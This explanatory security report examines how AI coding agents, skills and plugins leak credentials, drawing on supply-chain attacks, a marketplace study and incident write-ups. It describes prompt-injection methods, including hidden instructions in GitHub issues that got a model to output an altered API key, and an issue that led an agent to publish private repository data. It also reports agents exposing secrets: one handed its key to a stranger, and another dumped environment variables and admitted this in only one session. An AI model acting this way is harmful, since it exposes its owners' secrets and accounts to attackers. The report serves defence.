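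The security company Apiiro searched for published copies of this file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 public repositories (project folders stored with their history), according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of those copies, 1,122 held at least one real credential, and together they contained 1,379 different credentials. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories also covers older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams publish on purpose, and saved conversations with agents.

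About 1.1% of the published files contained a credential. More than a third of the 1,379 credentials opened a database directly. Others included 43 logins to public servers, some with full administrative rights, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One was the owner password for the database of a medical-records app. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, but one organization it warned confirmed that its key had been live. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, and 63 organizations were affected. Apiiro reproduced the behavior with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributes it to the Claude Code program, so switching to a newer model doesn't help.

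Claude Code tries to keep the file private. When it creates the file, it adds the name to a list of files that Git, the program that tracks changes to code, should leave out of uploads. But it uses the developer's personal list, which stays on one laptop, instead of the project's own list. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro as saying that the personal list doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already added to the project. Claude co-authored an upload that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories where the current file exposed a credential, so the agent had a part in publishing it in about half of the cases.

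Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program excludes the file when it creates it, so the exposed copies must have been made by hand and then uploaded. However, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 of the exposed credentials and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. People therefore don't seem to have typed the rules, though they may well have uploaded the files. Cherny also said that Claude Code had never removed credentials from saved commands and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leak. He suggested using auto mode, which doesn't require users to maintain such rules, but agreed with a reader that the same exposure could happen there. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

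### Why scanners miss these passwords

Many developers rely on scanners to catch a credential before or after it reaches GitHub. Two popular free scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, did poorly on Apiiro's 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%), TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and both missed 215.

Scanners mostly detect credentials by their format. Many providers start their keys with fixed letters, and a long random string stands out in ordinary text, so a scanner can find either without information about its purpose. A database password that a person chose has neither feature. In a saved command it is a short word after an option, much like a file name. A scanner could flag whatever follows the options that usually introduce a password, but it would need a list of those options for every program a developer might use. According to Apiiro, both scanners miss most such passwords.

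TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, an AI security company, scanned about 46,500 npm packages in April 2026 and found the Claude settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files (33 files in 30 packages) contained credentials. That is much higher than Apiiro's 1.1%, but it rests on only 428 files. These developers had accidentally published the file inside a finished package, where a scanner that checks only the code repository would have missed it.

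### Git history and other published copies

Deleting the file from a project doesn't remove the credential from GitHub. Git keeps every earlier version, and anyone who can open the repository can open those versions too. According to GitLab, hundreds of the credentials that Apiiro found were only in the history of deleted files. Other people may also have copied the whole repository, including its history, to their own accounts or machines. The owner can't remove the credential from those copies, so Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up the repository.

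GitGuardian's count includes this history and is much larger than Apiiro's. GitGuardian searched everything uploaded to public GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 and found 31,088 different credentials from Claude Code's settings files in 23,276 projects. Of those credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. It also found 613 in public images on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-packaged software. One token for the web company Cloudflare was in 559 versions of a single image, and cleaning up the project on GitHub would not have removed it from any of them.

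In the same analysis, new leaks of this kind peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know what changed and referred the question to Anthropic. These figures don't cover unpublished files, which can keep accumulating passwords on developers' laptops.

Apiiro also found credentials in agents' memory files, in notes that agents had written for the next session or for putting a website online, and in the approval settings of GitHub's Copilot assistant. Radware's *The New .env* deals with instruction files, which tell a coding agent about a project's conventions. The agent reads the file at the start of every session, so any key in it enters the agent's context and goes to the model provider each time, even if the work doesn't involve that key.

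GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of uploads written with Claude Code's help contained credentials, compared with 1.5% of all public uploads. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because people may use agents more for new projects, where they have to connect databases and outside services and so have more keys to leak. GitGuardian also cautions against reading the gap as a failure of the tool, since a person decides what to accept and upload.

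### What remains after uninstalling

Removing an agent can leave its credentials on the computer, though people tend to assume that its files are deleted too. *You Can't Just "Delete" OpenClaw*, a report by the security company OX Security on its tests, describes several ways that removal can fail. Keys that the testers removed through OpenClaw's web page were still on the computer afterward. Keys and settings also remained after they uninstalled the program with npm, the method that a web search is likely to turn up.

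The npm command deletes the program but leaves its data folder. OpenClaw's own uninstall command is meant to remove both, but it is part of the program, so anyone who has already used npm can no longer run it and has to find and delete the folder by hand. The folder may also have an unfamiliar name, because OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot. OX Security tells users to look for a `.clawdbot` folder even after running the official command.

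OX Security, which sells security software, ran these tests during OpenClaw's first surge of popularity, so a later version may clean up better. An owner can easily check by uninstalling the program and seeing whether the folder is still there. Someone who paid 199 yuan for remote removal would probably not know to look, and the seller could have run the npm command, shown the customer that OpenClaw no longer started, and left every key in place.

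Deleting the folder leaves any copies outside it, such as keys in environment variables, in a backup account or in the chat where somebody first pasted them. The shop's Telegram token would also keep working after the owners wiped the computer, until one of them revoked it through BotFather.

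## How stored credentials get out

A credential stored on the shop's computer can reach outsiders in three main ways. Another program on the computer can read the agent's files. An add-on can print or send the credentials it works with. The agent can give credentials away itself, because an attacker asked for them or because it opened the wrong file. In each case, the program or agent already has permission to read the credential, so an attacker doesn't have to break encryption or guess a password.

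### Other software on the machine

An infostealer is a malicious program that copies saved logins and other valuable files from a computer and sends them to its operator. In February 2026, Hudson Rock found one that had copied a victim's OpenClaw folder, although it had no module written for OpenClaw. It collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names. Hudson Rock gives `.openclaw` as an example of a folder name, which suggests that the malware was looking for the agent. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* gives a simpler explanation, that the malware searched for words such as "token" and "private key", which OpenClaw's files contain. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the program was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that has been active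 since 2018.

The thief got the owner's e-mail address and the Gateway token from the main settings file. An outsider could use the token to connect to the agent only if the Gateway was open to the network. Another file held the private key that identifies the owner's device to OpenClaw. An attacker with that key could sign messages as the device and perhaps pass OpenClaw's device identity check. The malware also took the agent's instructions and memory files. These probably contained notes on the owner's messages and appointments, which stay exposed even if the owner replaces the token and key.

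Hudson Rock reports no misuse of the stolen files and doesn't explain how the infostealer reached the computer. Fake installers are one known route. Trend Micro found the Vidar infostealer in fake Claude Code downloads on GitHub from 1 April 2026, within a day of Anthropic accidentally publishing the program's source code.

Strict file permissions don't stop malware that runs under the owner's account, as infostealers usually do, so the agent would have needed its own account or computer. Encrypting the files in place would probably help less, because infostealers already have modules that decrypt data saved by Chrome and Telegram. Hudson Rock expects infostealer developers to write similar modules for agents.

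A malicious package can search a machine in much the same way, and a popular one reaches thousands of machines at once. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that people and automated systems install about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, traces it to an automated check on GitHub that ran whenever an outsider proposed a change to the project. A proposal whose title contained commands could make the check run them with the project's permissions. The attackers exploited this to get the token that Nx used to publish its packages. The malicious versions were available for four hours.

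Each malicious version ran an install hook that searched for GitHub and npm tokens, private keys, keys in environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to make AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, list files that might be worth stealing. Then it used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository and upload the results. The hook encoded the results but did not encrypt them, so anyone who found the repository could read them.

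GitGuardian (2025) recorded 1,346 of these repositories, 1,079 of which contained at least one credential. It treats each of those as one compromised machine. The repositories held 2,349 different credentials, and about half still worked when GitGuardian tested them. GitHub had deleted nearly all of the repositories by then, but this did not disable the credentials.

On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 credentials in them, of which 11,168 worked, about ten times as many as in the original theft. Some of those probably belonged to people who had never installed Nx but had shared a repository with someone who had. Restricting each GitHub token to one or two repositories would have limited this second leak, because the attackers could only publish repositories that the stolen tokens had access to.

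The malware's attempt to use victims' AI tools mostly failed. GitGuardian counted 366 machines where the malware tried this, and the tools produced the requested list on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian attributes the failures to refusals, and some tools did explicitly object to what looked like credential theft. But a tool that wasn't logged in or had crashed would also produce no list, so the other 74% can't all be counted as refusals. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, argues that the attack depended on options that turn off the tools' permission prompts. Those prompts offer little protection against malware that can start the tool itself and choose the options.

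Nx noticed the attack because the malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that its real releases carry. npm still let people install them because it doesn't require that record. Nx has since stopped using a stored publishing token. npm now verifies Nx's release process through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who or what is making a request, and a person must approve each release with a second factor.

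### Shai-Hulud

The first version of the Shai-Hulud program, which could spread by itself, appeared in September 2025, a few weeks after the Nx attack. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* explains that the program steals a developer's npm publishing token, adds itself to every package the token can change and publishes the altered packages. If someone who installs one of those packages has their own publishing token, the program uses it to spread further.

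Later versions of Shai-Hulud search more places for credentials. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that earlier variants checked 189 locations, while one that GitGuardian analyzed in August 2026 checked 469, including the settings of AI tools. The attackers don't need to know in advance which credentials are valuable, because they can collect everything and sort it later. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* traces the August wave to the hijacked account of one developer, who maintains a storage library called keyv. The program spread to more than 400 packages that together have over 1.3 billion downloads a month. That figure is the packages' ordinary traffic, so it indicates how far the program could have spread, not how many machines it infected.

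The Hacker News recommends that developers replace long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones, as Nx did. This would have stopped versions of Shai-Hulud that relied on finding a token in a file, but it did not stop the wave of May 2026, which according to Akamai began without any stolen credential. The attackers planted code among the temporary files that TanStack, a popular family of web development packages, reuses between builds. Eight hours later, a TanStack developer started an ordinary release, which ran the planted code. The code copied the release process's temporary tokens from memory and exchanged them for permission to publish. The malicious packages carried a valid record of origin. Nx's manual approval might not have caught this either, because the release was genuine.

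The May version was also harder to remove because it added itself to Claude Code's session hooks, commands that run automatically during a session. Uninstalling the infected package left it in place. It also started a background program that monitors the stolen token and deletes everything in the victim's home folder if someone revokes the token. Revoking a stolen token is normally the right response, but here someone has to stop the background program first.

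Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same threat in a malicious package from October, the official connector for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. This isolation did not prevent the theft, which happened while developers were installing the connector on their own computers. Researchers detected the package about 11 minutes after its release. At its usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, there would have been about 13 downloads in that time.

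An attack can also leave few traces. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian news report on research by the security company Aikido, describes a campaign from 10 to 12 November 2026 in which attackers used 4,833 hijacked GitHub accounts to add malicious code to 8,093 repositories. In most of them, the code ran during the project's automated builds. It collected cloud logins, private keys, command histories and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then sent them to the attackers' servers or to Telegram. The attackers then restored the repositories, removing one malicious file after four minutes and reversing changes to another project after about 50 seconds, so an owner who looks today may see nothing wrong. The code also tried to create new credentials in the victims' cloud accounts, which could let the attackers back in even after a victim replaced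 the stolen ones.

### What 17,022 skills did with credentials

A skill runs with the agent's permissions, so it can usually read the agent's settings files and environment variables without asking for each one. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose credentials as a result. They counted a leak whenever a credential reached a recipient or channel that the skill had not declared and did not need for its stated purpose, which includes both theft and carelessness.

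The study drew a random tenth of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. The tests removed skills in stages.

| Stage | What kept a skill in | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nothing; every sampled skill counts | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | Its instructions or code mention credentials | 8,679 |
| Static analysis (reading without running) | Its instructions tell the agent to handle a credential or contain manipulative wording, or its code passes a credential to something that sends, logs or saves it | 3,156 |
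| Sandbox test | A credential showed up in network traffic, program output or an undeclared file | 1,427 |
| Manual review | Three researchers judged that the skill's purpose did not require the exposure | 520 |

For the sandbox test, Chen and colleagues ran each skill with Claude Code in its own isolated environment. They planted fake credentials with markers unique to each skill to show which skill had leaked one. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with hostile text in something it would read, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if a credential leaked in two of the ordinary runs or one of the hostile runs. The looser rule for hostile runs makes sense because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

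The 520 affected skills are 3.1% of the sample. Chen and colleagues judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious. If the sample is representative of the marketplace, about 5,200 of its skills exposed credentials, and roughly 830 of those were malicious. More than half of the careless skills (237) worked properly on ordinary tasks and leaked credentials only when they processed hostile text, so an owner who tried one for a week could easily have concluded it was safe.

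Debug output was by far the most common fault, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, or 73.5%. The share is 59% when the malicious skills' problems are included. A developer adds a line that prints the login token to check that the login works, then forgets to delete it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the developer's screen and do little harm. An agent's software, however, captures whatever a skill prints and adds it to the context, so that the model has a record of what the skill did. The software then sends the token to the model provider, as it would a key pasted into the chat, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the token by asking for it. One skill for Google's office services printed both the access token and the refresh token.

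Chen and colleagues say that 89.6% of the affected skills are exploitable, a stronger claim than the test supports for many of them. In 394 skills, a credential reached the program's output, but an attacker would still need to make the agent repeat it or find a way to read the transcript. Only 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker-controlled address. For the shop, a printed calendar token would be an exposure, and it could become a theft if text in a customer's e-mail caused the agent to include the token in its reply.

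Agent software could prevent much of this by removing credentials from a skill's output before the model receives it, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Such a filter would probably miss many ordinary passwords, as gitleaks and TruffleHog do.

Developers had published their own credentials inside 107 skills. One web-scraping skill, for example, included its developer's login session for a website. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the upload notes of 72% of these cases and suggest that coding assistants are spreading bad habits. That may be true, but AI assistance is common among people who write skills, and the 72% means little without a comparable figure for skills that didn't leak credentials.

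After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with published credentials. The same credentials were still in more than 50 forks (copies of a repository under other people's accounts), so the developers could protect themselves only by revoking the credentials.

The study probably undercounts credential leaks. It covers one marketplace, and its detailed code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript and lost track of a credential when the code copied it from one variable to another. Each sandbox run ended after two minutes, so it would have missed a skill that waited longer before stealing anything.

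### Malicious add-ons

A malicious skill can look ordinary to the person installing it. One in Chen and colleagues' sample offered weather forecasts and secretly sent the user's credential file to an outside address. Of the 83 malicious skills, 55 let an attacker run commands on the machine, which is worse than stealing one key because it exposes everything else the user can read. Thirty-one combined several techniques, most often disguising the code to get past scanners and then downloading something more harmful.

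A skill for the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit fetched a program that showed a fake Mac password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys. After ClawHub's maintainers banned the publisher, a search by name found four remaining forks. Chen and colleagues searched for the harmful code itself and found it in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

The count of 83 malicious skills doesn't measure how many victims there were. One of the skills, named "badguy1", attempts five kinds of attack at once and looks more like a demonstration than a serious attempt to fool anyone. Malicious skills made up 0.49% of Chen and colleagues' sample, compared with about 0.16% in an earlier study they cite, which confirmed 157 among 98,380. The two studies used different collections and methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem is growing.

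In 76.3% of the affected skills, the leak depended on both the instructions and the code, so a review before installation, whether by a person or a scanner, needs to check them together. For instance, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a script, which then forwards it somewhere the instructions don't mention. The request for a key and the function that forwards it would each look ordinary if checked alone.

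An add-on that passes a careful review can later become malicious. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers took over a legitimate OpenClaw memory plugin in September and published three malicious versions. The code ran when the Gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, so blocking install hooks would not have stopped it. It collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other API keys and sent them to the attackers' server.

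Another campaign used victims' own agents to steal credentials. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes at least 19 packages that the security company Socket found in February, some named with misspellings of OpenClaw and Claude Code. The packages collected keys for nine model providers and added a fake MCP server to the settings of coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor. The server offered three harmless-looking tools with hidden instructions for the agent to read private keys and environment files and save copies for later collection. Because agents routinely read project files, this looks like normal work to the owner. The second stage of the malware waited at least 48 hours, so a two-minute test would have ended before it ran.

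Add-ons for code editors have the same access. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that someone used the verified Anthropic account on the editor Cursor's marketplace to publish a malicious version of the Claude Code extension. Cursor said the malicious version affected about 5,000 computers and was not written by Anthropic. It collected the names of environment variables, though apparently not their values, and tried to set up permanent remote access. Cursor said the remote access should have failed on most machines because of mistakes in the code. Where it worked, updating the extension doesn't remove it.

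Some extensions collect credentials without any break-in. Zargarov's *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* examines CodeAudit AI, an extension that offers to review code. It uploads any text longer than about 50 characters that the user pastes into the editor, even if the user hasn't asked for a review. A short key pasted by itself might fall below that limit, but a settings file full of keys would not. The extension sends the text over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the same network could also read it.

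### Agents that give credentials away

Most agents can expose a credential without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, from November 2026, describes a case that the security company NordLayer found. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a company's software. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab token from an environment file, which also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to the outside company that ran its model.

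In one session the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file. To find the token, it printed every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted what it had done and recommended replacing the credentials, but they had already left the company. It had apparently made no such admission in the earlier sessions. TechRadar's account includes no sign that anyone misused the credentials.

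Storing the credentials separately would have prevented most of this exposure. The assistant needed one GitLab token, and if that token had been in its own file, each session would have exposed only the token. Telling the assistant to take just one line from the file would have been a weaker fix, because agents don't retain rules between sessions and sometimes break explicit ones, according to NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika.

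Roleke got a similar result in a small test with six sample projects containing realistic fake credentials. The agents received an ordinary request to look around the code and help with setup. Every agent leaked at least one credential in every project, on every run.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost an API key because an attacker asked an agent for it (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server and controlling them through a web page that required a Google login. An AI tool had written most of the page's code, and a flaw in that code silently turned off the login check, leaving the page open to anyone on the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker told an agent to reveal its model-provider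 key, and the agent did. The attacker also added their own key to the server to get back in later.

Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff regularly run very large experiments and were used to odd errors from model providers, including messages that they had reached their usage limits. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone when the provider was rejecting requests because of those limits. And the model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill and, at the time, no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

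A small business would at least get a bill, although if it pays monthly it could also take three weeks to find out. Many providers allow a spending limit or an alert, which the business could set in a few minutes. The theft did METR relatively little harm because the key gave access only to models that anyone can use. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models separate, and this researcher had no access to them. It has since tightened its rules about putting its credentials on personal machines, begun reviewing applications before researchers make them public, and added spending alerts where it can.

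The attacker in METR's case could talk to the agent directly. An attacker can also leave a message where the agent will read it. Microsoft tested this with Claude Code's GitHub Action and published the results in June 2026. A GitHub Action is a job that GitHub runs on a temporary computer when something happens in a project, and this one lets Claude Code respond to new issues (bug reports and requests). Strangers can put text in the agent's context by opening issues on a public project. The job also needs an Anthropic API key, which the agent's program held in an environment variable.

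When outsiders could trigger a job, Anthropic had the agent's commands run in an isolated environment without the credentials. But the agent's file-reading tool worked outside that environment. Linux makes a running program's environment variables available as a file, so the agent could open that file and find the key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, a hidden message described the task as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form, which the model provided. GitHub's scanner, which blanks out keys it recognizes, didn't recognize the altered one. An attacker could then have read the key in a public comment, for example, if the project allowed the agent to post one.

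Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which blocks the tool from opening such files. Microsoft describes no real thefts through this gap, though it had seen people hide instructions in issues on public projects that used AI tools from several companies.

The fix closes one path to the key. Microsoft also advises that an automated AI job should never combine text from untrusted people, access to secrets, and a way to change things or send information out, which is the combination that made this path dangerous. The shop's agent has all three because it reads mail from strangers, has the shop's credentials, and sends replies. The owners installed it for customer service, which requires reading that mail and replying to it, so they can only change its access to secrets.

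### Why telling the model to keep a secret is weak

Instructing an agent never to reveal a password or key helps a little. Some AI tools refused to assist the Nx malware, and Microsoft recommends clear instructions about which text to distrust, as an extra layer that stops simple attacks.

The model receives the owner's instruction and the attacker's text in the same context and has to judge which one to follow. It won't judge the same way every time. If a model refuses 99% of attempts to get a key out of it, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 e-mails to a shop takes little time or money. Real attempts are not independent, but this may favour the attacker, who can see what failed and change the wording.

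The attacker can also hide that a secret is involved. In Microsoft's test, the model tended somewhat to protect keys, but the altered form was enough to get around this. NordLayer's case involved no attacker. The assistant read the credentials because its task seemed to need them. An order not to reveal them to strangers might not have stopped it, since it was only following the project's instructions. By the time a model decides whether to repeat a key, the key is already in its context, and the company that runs the model has received it.

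To prevent an attacker from talking the agent into revealing a key, the key has to be stored where neither the agent nor anything it runs can read it. The attacker might still persuade the agent to use its access to the account, but couldn't take the key and use it from another machine. Keeping the key out of the instructions and the chat is not enough. In the GitHub Action, the key was in neither, and the agent got it from a file it could open.

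## What changes when an agent keeps access to accounts

An agent installed to handle the shop's mail can read, send and delete that mail at any hour without asking the owners, even if they store every key out of its reach. This is standing access, which means permission that lasts between tasks without new approval. A stranger whose message changes what the agent does can use some of that access without stealing a password or key.

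### One password, three holders

A threat model sets out what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what those people can do. The shop owners want to keep customers' messages private, stop strangers from writing as the shop, and avoid losing mail. An attacker might copy the password or run a program on the shop's computer. Anyone who knows the shop's address can also send it an e-mail, which is much easier.

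How much effect that e-mail can have depends on who or what holds the password. The table compares an owner, a fixed script that sends each new customer an acknowledgment, and an agent.

| What the attacker does | Owner holds the password | Script holds the password | Agent holds the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the password | Can use the mailbox from any machine | The same | The same |
| Sends the shop an e-mail | Can try to deceive the owner, who may stop and check | Gets an acknowledgment, and nothing more unless the script has a bug | Can try to steer the agent toward anything its tools and the password permit |
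| Runs a program on the shop's computer | Can capture the password when the owner types it | Can read the stored password | Can read the stored password or change the agent's saved instructions |
| Nothing (there is no attacker) | The owner makes mistakes, usually one message at a time | A bug repeats in the same way on every run | The agent may misread a request and act on the whole mailbox |

People can be persuaded too. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025) lists phone calls from fake help desks among the common ways attackers get into companies. But an owner knows the regular customers and can phone one before doing anything drastic. A script is much harder to manipulate this way because it doesn't act on the meaning of a message. It can still have a bug that lets text run as a command, as the automated check that the Nx attackers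 exploited did.

*Agent Authenticator*, a design by an independent researcher, lists three reasons why trusting an agent with credentials is riskier than trusting a human developer with them. The agent routinely reads untrusted text, it starts other programs whose behavior its safeguards don't monitor, and it acts quickly, without a person checking each step. The paper's threat model covers four attackers: one who writes text the agent reads, one who runs malicious code under the same user account, one who operates servers the agent might contact, and one who controls the software on a rented cloud machine where the agent runs.

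The threat model excludes attackers who have administrator rights on a developer's machine. That is a reasonable limit for a design, but some owners can't assume attackers lack those rights. On the hosting template that runs OpenClaw as root, a malicious skill would have unlimited rights from the start.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their own authority on other people's behalf before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, also collected usage statistics. To let the compiler save them, Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

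Users could ask the compiler to save debugging notes in a file of their choice. One user chose the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with the notes. Tymshare lost its billing information, although nobody had stolen a password or broken into anything.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to save there. Tymshare let the compiler "switch hats" by specifying whether it was opening a file on its own authority or the user's. This worked for the billing file, but other programs needed to switch between more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

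In Hardy's account, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permission that applies to whatever a program asks for, without the program having to specify which permission it is using or who gave it. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an object that identifies a particular file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having one. Lecture slides in UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* show a modern equivalent, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

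The shop's agent works for both the owners and the customers who write to it. When a customer asks for a copy of their own invoice, the agent finds it using the owners' access to the mailbox, which is what the owners want. When a customer asks for somebody else's invoice, the agent has the same access, and the mail service checks only that the password is correct. Having the agent switch between the owners' permissions and the customer's would help little, because the agent would have to choose which to use. A message that misleads it about what to do can also mislead it about whose request it is carrying out.

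Capabilities would help more. The shop's mailbox password lets the agent open every customer's messages. If a capability let it open only the messages of the customer it was answering, it couldn't pass on anyone else's.

### One token for public and private code

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows a confused deputy with an AI model in place of the compiler. The security company's researchers created a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app through GitHub's official MCP server, giving the app access to all of the repositories.

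The researchers, posing as a stranger, opened an issue on the public repository asking for more publicity for the project's author, based on the author's other work. Then, posing as the owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, went through the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

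The attacker in this demonstration never has the token. The agent reads issues, opens the owner's repositories and proposes a change, all of which the owner might ordinarily ask it to do, and GitHub's server carried out valid requests made with a valid token. Invariant Labs therefore considers the problem a fault in how people assemble agent systems, which GitHub could not fix by changing its server.

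Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action unless the user turns this off. The leak therefore depends on the owner choosing "Always Allow", as Invariant Labs says many do, or approving requests without reading them. An owner who read the requests would have had a chance to stop the leak when the agent asked to open the first private repository.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison calls the combination behind the case the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Microsoft's advice on automated AI jobs also warns against a similar combination. Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent could still have read the malicious issue, but it could not then have opened a private repository. The rule would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories,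 such as updating a website and the separate library it uses.

Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, and it staged a single demonstration with Claude 4 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a current model. The company's stronger argument for limits outside the model is that training can't anticipate every owner's circumstances. Many developers routinely copy text from one repository to another, and a model may have no way of knowing that this owner would object.

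### Eighteen paths in the shop

The GitHub case had one channel for outside text and one account. The shop's agent has more of both. Suppose it reads customers' mail, calendar invitations and issues on the website's public repository, all of which can contain text from strangers. (Telegram is excluded because the agent accepts private messages only from the owners.) The agent also has access to six accounts, including its own control panel, whose password it can probably read in its settings file. Text from any of the three channels might lead it to act on any of the six accounts, so there are 18 paths from a stranger to an account.

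Now suppose the owners run three separate agents, each with one channel and two of the accounts. Each agent has 1 × 2 = 2 paths, which makes 6 in all. An issue on the website's repository could still affect the GitHub account, but it could no longer affect the mailbox.

The even split is simpler than a real one would be, because every agent needs access to a model and every separate OpenClaw installation has its own control panel. If each of the three agents had one working account (the mailbox, the calendar or GitHub) plus its own model key, chat bot and control panel, there would be 3 × 4 = 12 paths. The owners would mostly care about the paths to the mailbox, calendar and code. The single agent has 9 of those, and the three separate agents have 3 in total under either split.

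Because each channel can lead to each account, risk builds up as an owner adds conveniences one at a time. A seventh account gives the single agent three more paths, one for each channel. A fourth channel, such as web browsing, adds one path for each account. Asia Times lists e-wallets among the things people connect to agents, along with e-mail and storage. An owner might see connecting an e-wallet as a single decision about payments, but it also makes every customer e-mail a possible route to the money.

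The count does not measure probability, and some paths are much worse than others. The mailbox is probably the worst, since many services send password-reset links by e-mail. An agent that can open only the mailbox may therefore be able to get into accounts that nobody connected to it. Six paths is the best case for this arrangement, because separate agents can become linked again by accident. If all three agents run under one user account on the same computer, each can read the others' credentials. The mail agent could also send an invitation containing a stranger's text, which the calendar agent would then read.

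Anyone allowed to give the agent orders also gains access to its accounts. OpenClaw warns that if everyone in a shared workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service, can message the agent, any of them can make it run commands or use its files and browser within the limits its owner has set. Any of them could also get it to hand over sensitive data, and malicious text from one person can affect results for the others. A part-time assistant at the shop who has never had the mailbox password could ask the agent for last year's correspondence.

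According to OpenClaw, a shared agent is acceptable when its users all belong to one group whose members trust each other, such as a company team, and the agent does only business work. The agent should then have its own machine, user account and browser profile, with no personal Apple or Google accounts and no personal password manager. The two owners fit that description, but they would not if one of them connected a personal calendar, or if they installed the skill that opens their 1Password store and the store contained personal logins.

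### Four kinds of failure

*Agent Authenticator* sorts the problems in five publicly analyzed incidents into four classes. The shop's setup has all of them.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine can read the credential, which works from anywhere | The mailbox password is in a file that any program under the owner's account can open |
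| Controls inside the agent | The safeguards run inside the program that they are supposed to restrict | The rule against deleting mail is a sentence in the agent's instructions |
| Over-broad scope | The credential permits far more than the task requires, for far longer | The GitHub token covers every repository that its owner can reach, not just the website |
| Missing attribution | Services can't distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it | A reply from the agent and a reply from either owner look the same to the mail service |

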